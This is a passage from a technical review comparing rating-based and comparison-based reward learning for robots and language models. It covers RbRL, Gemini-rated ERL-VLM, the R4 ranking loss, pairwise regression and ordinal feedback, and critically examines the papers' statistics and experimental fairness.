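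The number of classes alone cannot explain the fall in performance on Quadruped. When the group varied $k$ in other experiments in January 2025, it found that performance on Quadruped improved from two classes to six at $k=1$. The setting of $k$ may be part of the reason for the fall, as one would expect from the loss formula, but other differences between the experiments could also matter.

The table was mainly meant as a baseline for a new method. Wu and colleagues add a penalty to the policy update that is meant to push the agent away from the behaviour in every rating class except the highest, and most strongly from the lowest. They measure the current behaviour's distance from each class with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

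Average returns were higher with the penalty in nearly all settings, but slightly lower on Finger-spin and Quadruped at three classes. The largest reported gain, 226% on Quadruped with five classes, is not reliable. It is based on a return of 742.05 ± 50.99, which exactly matches the one for Walker with four classes, probably because of a copying error.

In their separate multi-task experiments, Wu and colleagues set the synthetic rater's thresholds by hand for each task. They collected all the ratings early in training, when, as they note, most clips fall into the low classes. Under these conditions, the position of the lowest thresholds may matter more than the number of classes. Two classes divided at the middle of the robot's current range of performance can be more informative than six classes if nearly every clip lies below the first of the six-class thresholds.

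Imbalance is probably not the whole explanation, though. In a task where a robot arm must reach a target, Kharyal and colleagues also found that the results of RbRL depend strongly on the number of classes. They had drawn equal numbers of clips from each class for their experiments with fixed data sets.

How to choose the number of classes in advance is still an open question. Wu and colleagues suggest setting the boundaries between classes using the "just noticeable difference" from psychology, the smallest change in a stimulus that a person can detect. This would need experiments with people, because a program that reads the true reward can detect any difference.

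## Revised losses, AI raters and labels for language models, 2025 to 2026

At the speed White and colleagues measured, one person would need almost 12 hours to give 10,000 ratings. Luu and colleagues get ratings from Gemini 1.5 Pro instead, a Google vision-language model that takes images and text as input and produces text. In their method, ERL-VLM, they give Gemini images of the agent's behaviour and a short description of the task. They prompt it first to analyse the images and then to rate the behaviour based on that analysis.

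They tested it in two simulators. In MetaWorld, a robot arm moves objects on a table, and each segment is a single image. The program leaves the arm out of the picture to make the object easier to judge. In ALFRED, an agent follows written instructions in a kitchen, and Gemini receives a series of images with the actions between them.

### Too many "bad" ratings

Setting the class boundaries separately for each batch of 512 segments causes problems when nearly all the early ratings are "bad". If one rating in 500 is better than "bad", about 36% of batches contain only "bad" segments, so there are no classes for the boundaries to separate. If one in 100 is better, single-class batches are rare, but a batch may contain anywhere from one to ten better ratings, so the boundary jumps from batch to batch even when the predictions stay the same.

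Besides drawing every batch from all the classes, known as stratified sampling, Luu and colleagues made two other changes. Class weights make errors on rare ratings count for more. They also replaced cross-entropy with the mean absolute error, which adds up the differences between the predicted class probabilities and the label. Because the probabilities sum to 1, this equals

$$2\,(1-Q(c)),$$

where $Q(c)$ is the predicted probability of the class that Gemini chose.

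This last change is meant to limit the effect of wrong ratings. Cross-entropy, $-\log Q(c)$, grows without limit as $Q(c)$ approaches zero, so a few badly wrong labels can dominate training. The absolute error never exceeds 2, and its slope approaches zero for labels to which the reward model assigns almost no probability.

However, Luu and colleagues leave out $k$, so with two equally wide classes $Q(c)$ stays between 0.38 and 0.62. The gradient of cross-entropy is then only 1.65 times as large for the most contradictory label as for the most agreeable one, while the gradient of the absolute error is the same size for both. In the ablation on the three MetaWorld tasks, switching to absolute error helped more than the other two changes, although one would expect a modest difference from so small a ratio. The other two changes also helped, mainly in sweeping a puck into a hole and opening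 a drawer, but Luu and colleagues removed them together, so their separate effects are unknown.

### How well Gemini's ratings worked

ERL-VLM had the highest success rate in six of seven task groups, averaged over three runs. The comparison included RL-VLM-F, an earlier method in which the vision-language model compares two images or segments. RL-VLM-F did about as well as ERL-VLM at opening a drawer but much worse elsewhere, and in ALFRED it learned almost nothing. Luu and colleagues used Gemini for both methods and gave each the same number of queries, 10,000 in MetaWorld and 1,500 in ALFRED.

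The ALFRED result may exaggerate the advantage of ratings. Gemini was prompted to rate every transition in a segment, and one published answer contains 12 ratings. A comparison query returns only one label, or none if Gemini is unsure. If the budget counts queries, ERL-VLM could have received many more labels. The MetaWorld test is fairer in this respect because each image gets one rating. However, Luu and colleagues could not reproduce RL-VLM-F's published performance on one of the three MetaWorld tasks, kicking a ball into a goal.

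A further test used a real robot arm and 50 human demonstrations per task, which Gemini had rated. The arm opened a drawer in 60% of attempts when trained with these ratings, compared with 37% when rewarded only for finishing the task and 23% when it imitated the demonstrations. The test did not include a comparison-based method.

Luu and colleagues had Gemini rate expert demonstrations ten times and checked its "bad" and "good" ratings against whether the task was complete at that moment. Gemini was right 90% of the time on the puck task, 65% on the drawer task and 67% on the ball task. Accuracy varied little between trials, and they conclude that the inconsistencies are minor. But a rater that is wrong about a third of the time in every trial may be repeating the same errors, which a more robust loss cannot average out.

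Gemini's ratings depended on the number of classes it could choose from. Two classes worked best for the puck, which is either in the hole or not, and three for the drawer, which can be partly open. Four classes made performance worse on both tasks, and Gemini sometimes rated a fully open drawer "bad" or "very bad". Luu and colleagues recommend having the model rate a few known examples repeatedly before choosing a scale.

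### R4: learning only the order of the classes

Kharyal and colleagues change the loss more radically. Their method, R4, draws one segment from each rating class, predicts each segment's return and ranks the returns. The loss is the average squared difference between these ranks and the ratings.

An ordinary rank is no use for training a network, because a small change in a return usually leaves the rank as it was. R4 therefore uses a differentiable sort, which produces "soft" ranks that shift gradually as one return approaches another. In their example, three segments have ratings of 2, 3 and 1, and their soft ranks are 1, 3 and 2. The loss is

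$$\frac{(1-2)^2+(3-3)^2+(2-1)^2}{3}=\frac{2}{3}.$$

Training lowers it by raising the return of the first segment above that of the third. Each update uses 64 such draws. A segment alone in its class appears in all 64, while one in a class of 40 appears in one or two. This balances the classes automatically, but it also gives a single mistaken rating in a rare class a large influence.

Kharyal and colleagues prove that a reward function minimises this loss exactly when it gives every segment in a higher class a larger return than every segment in a lower class. They call the set of these reward functions complete, because it contains the rater's true reward function, and minimal, because no other loss could narrow it further without extra assumptions. The theorem assumes that a fixed reward function determines each return, that the rater divides the returns into classes without error, and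 that the network can represent the true reward. The sort need not be exact, and with four classes each soft rank may be off by up to about 0.41.

The guarantee covers only the order of the rated segments. A reward satisfies it whether it places "good" barely above "ok" or far above it. The size of that gap could change how an agent behaves, especially in states that no rater has seen.

Kharyal and colleagues show that, if ratings contain errors, the expected loss is lowest when a segment's rank equals its average rating. Random mistakes are therefore harmless if better segments still get higher ratings on average. The derivation ignores that errors also change which segments R4 draws together. In a simulated pendulum task, R4 did about as well with 80% of the ratings moved up or down by one class as RbRL did with 10% moved.

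### Is the criticism of RbRL fair?

Kharyal and colleagues say that RbRL needs someone to specify the class boundaries. But White and colleagues' method computes them from the ratings and the predicted returns, so the user chooses only the number of classes and $k$. When a new class appears, the same rule can place its boundary.

They are right that RbRL erases real differences by pulling the segments in a class together, but the pull can be weak. Suppose the "bad" clips have a normalised return of 0, the "good" clips 1, and two "ok" clips 0.3 and 0.7. With $k=30$, each "ok" clip has a loss of about 0.022, and moving both to 0.5 lowers this to 0.007. In the earlier worked example, two clips in the wrong order each added 2.63 to the loss. At this setting RbRL mostly corrects the order first, then slowly pulls the returns within each class together.

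R4 does not flatten them, because it never ranks two segments from the same class against each other. This also means it learns nothing directly about which of two "good" segments is better, so any difference between them has to come from what the network learned from other classes.

### The evidence for R4

The most controlled comparison of the R4 and RbRL losses used fixed sets of simulated ratings, with equal numbers in each class and the same training procedure for both. On Reacher, where a robot arm moves to a target, agents trained with R4 ended with an average return of −19.9, against −39.1 with RbRL. On the pendulum and a running robot, agents trained with R4 learned significantly faster, but the differences in final return were not significant with five runs per method.

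In another experiment, a program kept giving new labels as the agent learned. Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with RbRL and three comparison-based methods on six tasks. They report that R4 learned significantly faster than all four methods in three tasks and reached higher final returns in four tasks. They set the significance threshold at $p<0.0125$ because they made four comparisons per task. But the p-values for learning speed in their appendix meet this threshold against all four methods in only one task, teaching a humanoid robot to stand.

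The final returns do meet it in four tasks, although some of those $p$-values look too small. On Walker, R4 ended at 737 ± 173 and QPA, a comparison-based method, at 627 ± 199, with a reported $p$ of 0.005. With that spread and five runs per method, $p$ would be about 0.4. The test may have treated episodes from the same run as independent.

The budget in this experiment counts a comparison of two clips as one label, which favours the comparison-based methods, but the rating scale favoured R4. R4's simulated rater began with 16 classes on Walker, eight of them for returns below 100 out of a possible 1,000, and later merged some of the low ones. RbRL, with its default settings, reached only 77 on this task, whereas Wu and colleagues had reported more than 600 for it on Walker under different conditions. The results therefore reflect the finer scale and the choice of settings as well as the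 new loss.

Kharyal and colleagues also ran a study with eight people, seven of whom worked in computing. Seven participants rated Reacher and six rated Hopper, the one-legged robot. They could choose their own scale, extend it when they saw something worse than before, replay clips and skip any they were unsure about. Some rating classes ended up with a single clip. For each person, R4 and RbRL learned from the same 100 ratings.

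Average final returns on Hopper were 1,410 for R4 and 724 for RbRL. On Reacher they were −27.65 and −44.62. R4 was clearly better on both, but neither did well on Reacher. The human-rated clips used for training averaged −13.27 there, which is better than R4's result, and the worst clip scored −45.03, about the same as RbRL's result.

Participants reported an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, not counting the first three, who finished before the researchers introduced the questionnaire. This suggests that rating was easy. Nobody in the study gave comparisons, so it did not test whether rating was easier than comparing.

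### Turning ratings into comparisons

R4 collects ratings but uses only the order they imply. Any set of ratings can supply comparisons this way. For example, 100 clips form 4,950 pairs. If the ratings are spread evenly over five classes, 950 pairs have both clips in the same class, and the other 4,000 have a known order. One could train an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on those 4,000 pairs without asking anyone to compare clips.

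However, one careless rating can put dozens of pairs in the wrong order, because each clip appears in 80 of the 4,000 pairs. Comparisons also cannot be converted back into ratings, because they do not by themselves show which clips deserve to be called "good".

The question put to the rater and the loss fitted to the answers are therefore separate choices:

| What the rater does | What the loss uses | Example |
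|---|---|---|
| Rates one clip | The probability of each class | RbRL, ERL-VLM |
| Rates one clip | The order of the classes | R4 |
| Scores one text | Differences between scores | Pairwise regression, described below |
| Compares two clips or texts | Which one is better | Christiano and colleagues |
| Grades how much better one text is | The graded answer | Ordinal feedback, described below |

### The same choice for language models

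Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for language models usually relies on comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train the language model to imitate good answers, then fit a reward model to people's choices between two answers, and finally train the language model to earn a high predicted reward without moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

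One of their examples is the question of who is president of South Africa. One answer names Jacob Zuma, and the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The comparison records that the rater preferred the second answer. A rating could also have recorded that the first was out of date and of little use.

Liu and colleagues explain that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. That is a good reason to collect comparisons instead of more demonstrations, but it doesn't show that people compare answers more reliably than they rate them.

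Text also differs from robot control. The reward model usually gives one reward to a whole answer, so it does not have to divide a rating among 50 steps. Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, whereas two robot clips usually begin in different situations. White and colleagues measured rating speed on clips of one or two seconds, so their results are weak evidence of how long people need to judge a page of text.

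The missing absolute reward level does no harm in training language models, because adding the same constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt doesn't change which answer is best. A developer would need the level to tell whether even the best answer was good enough to show a user.

### When pairwise losses help

Lee and colleagues keep the labels fixed and vary only the loss. Each of $N_x$ prompts has $N_a$ answers with numerical scores. Pointwise regression fits every score $r_{ij}$ directly by minimising the average of

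$$\big(f(x_i,a_{ij})-r_{ij}\big)^2,$$

where $f(x_i,a_{ij})$ is the predicted score of answer $j$ to prompt $i$. Pairwise regression fits the differences between answers to the same prompt:

$$\big[\big(f(x_i,a_{ij})-f(x_i,a_{ik})\big)-(r_{ij}-r_{ik})\big]^2.$$

Suppose two answers to an easy question score 8 and 9, and two answers to a hard one score 2 and 4. The pointwise model has to fit the large gap in average score between the questions, while the pairwise model only has to fit the differences within each question, which are 1 and 2.

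The pairwise loss equals the pointwise loss with a free offset for each prompt, up to a constant factor. Estimating these offsets uses half of the information in the scores when each prompt has two answers, and one eighth when each has eight.

This drawback can be worth accepting when the scores contain an offset that depends only on the prompt. If the model cannot represent this offset, Lee and colleagues' error bound for pointwise regression includes a term that does not vanish with more data, whereas the pairwise bound has no such term.

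If there is no offset to remove, the comparison depends on how the answers vary. For a linear model with $d$ features and $N=N_xN_a$ scores, the bounds are, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\text{pointwise: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{N}+\frac{R^2\alpha_0^2 d}{N^2},\qquad \text{pairwise: } \frac{\sigma^2 d_C}{N}+\frac{R^2\alpha_C^2 d_C}{N^2}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, $R$ is the largest possible score, and $d_C$ is the number of feature directions that vary among answers to the same prompt. The two $\alpha$ values are larger when the data rarely cover some directions. For example, if the sampled answers to each prompt are either nearly all polite or nearly all rude, differences within a prompt carry little information about politeness, and $\alpha_C$ is large. Pointwise regression can still learn about politeness by comparing scores across prompts.

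A simulation with 200 contexts and eight sampled actions in each shows the size of these effects. In one setting, only 2% of the samples came from the group of actions that the agent usually avoided. Without an offset, regret (the reward lost through wrong choices) was only 0.004 lower for pointwise regression than for pairwise regression. With the largest offset, it was 0.249 lower for pairwise regression. Pointwise regression had a large advantage only when the data contained no samples from the avoided group. Its regret was then 0.839 lower without an offset and still 0.569 lower with the largest one.

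Lee and colleagues then experimented with real text. A small Llama model wrote 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and three existing reward models scored them. They trained linear models on some of these scores to pick the best answer to new prompts. With at least 64 scored answers per prompt, pairwise regression did better for all three reward models. With 512, it reduced regret by 9.7% to 24%.

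The scores for these answers came from the three reward models, not from people, and few projects could pay people to rate 64 answers to each of 800 training prompts. The source of the scores may also favour pairwise regression. If the reward models were trained on comparisons, as is usual, their scores for each prompt could be shifted by an arbitrary amount, which taking differences removes. A further test on competition mathematics adds little evidence. The pairwise models solved 16 and 13 of 100 problems, against 15 and 10 for the pointwise models, with a single search run each.

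The analysis suggests having the same person rate all the answers to a prompt, because that person's strictness then cancels when the loss takes differences. It does not cancel if a strict person rates one answer and a lenient person rates the other.

### Graded comparisons of text

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) still has raters compare two responses but allows finer answers than "A" or "B". Its central assumption, which it calls the "wisdom of the crowd", is that graded labels are right on average. If people prefer A with probability 0.7, the average label should also be 0.7.

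Finer labels can help because they can vary less around the same average. Binary labels for this pair are 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest, so their variance is 0.21. Suppose people instead use a five-level scale (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and answer 0.75 in 80% of cases and 0.5 in 20%. The average is still 0.7, but the variance is only 0.01, so the reward model needs far fewer labels to learn the same preference. The gain disappears if people give only the two extreme answers, and the assumption fails if they systematically overstate small differences.

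The experiments trained reward models with binary, three-level, five-level and "oracle" labels. Finer labels produced more accurate reward models, both on text similar to the training data and on other text. This supports giving raters of text more than two options, although the labels are still relative.
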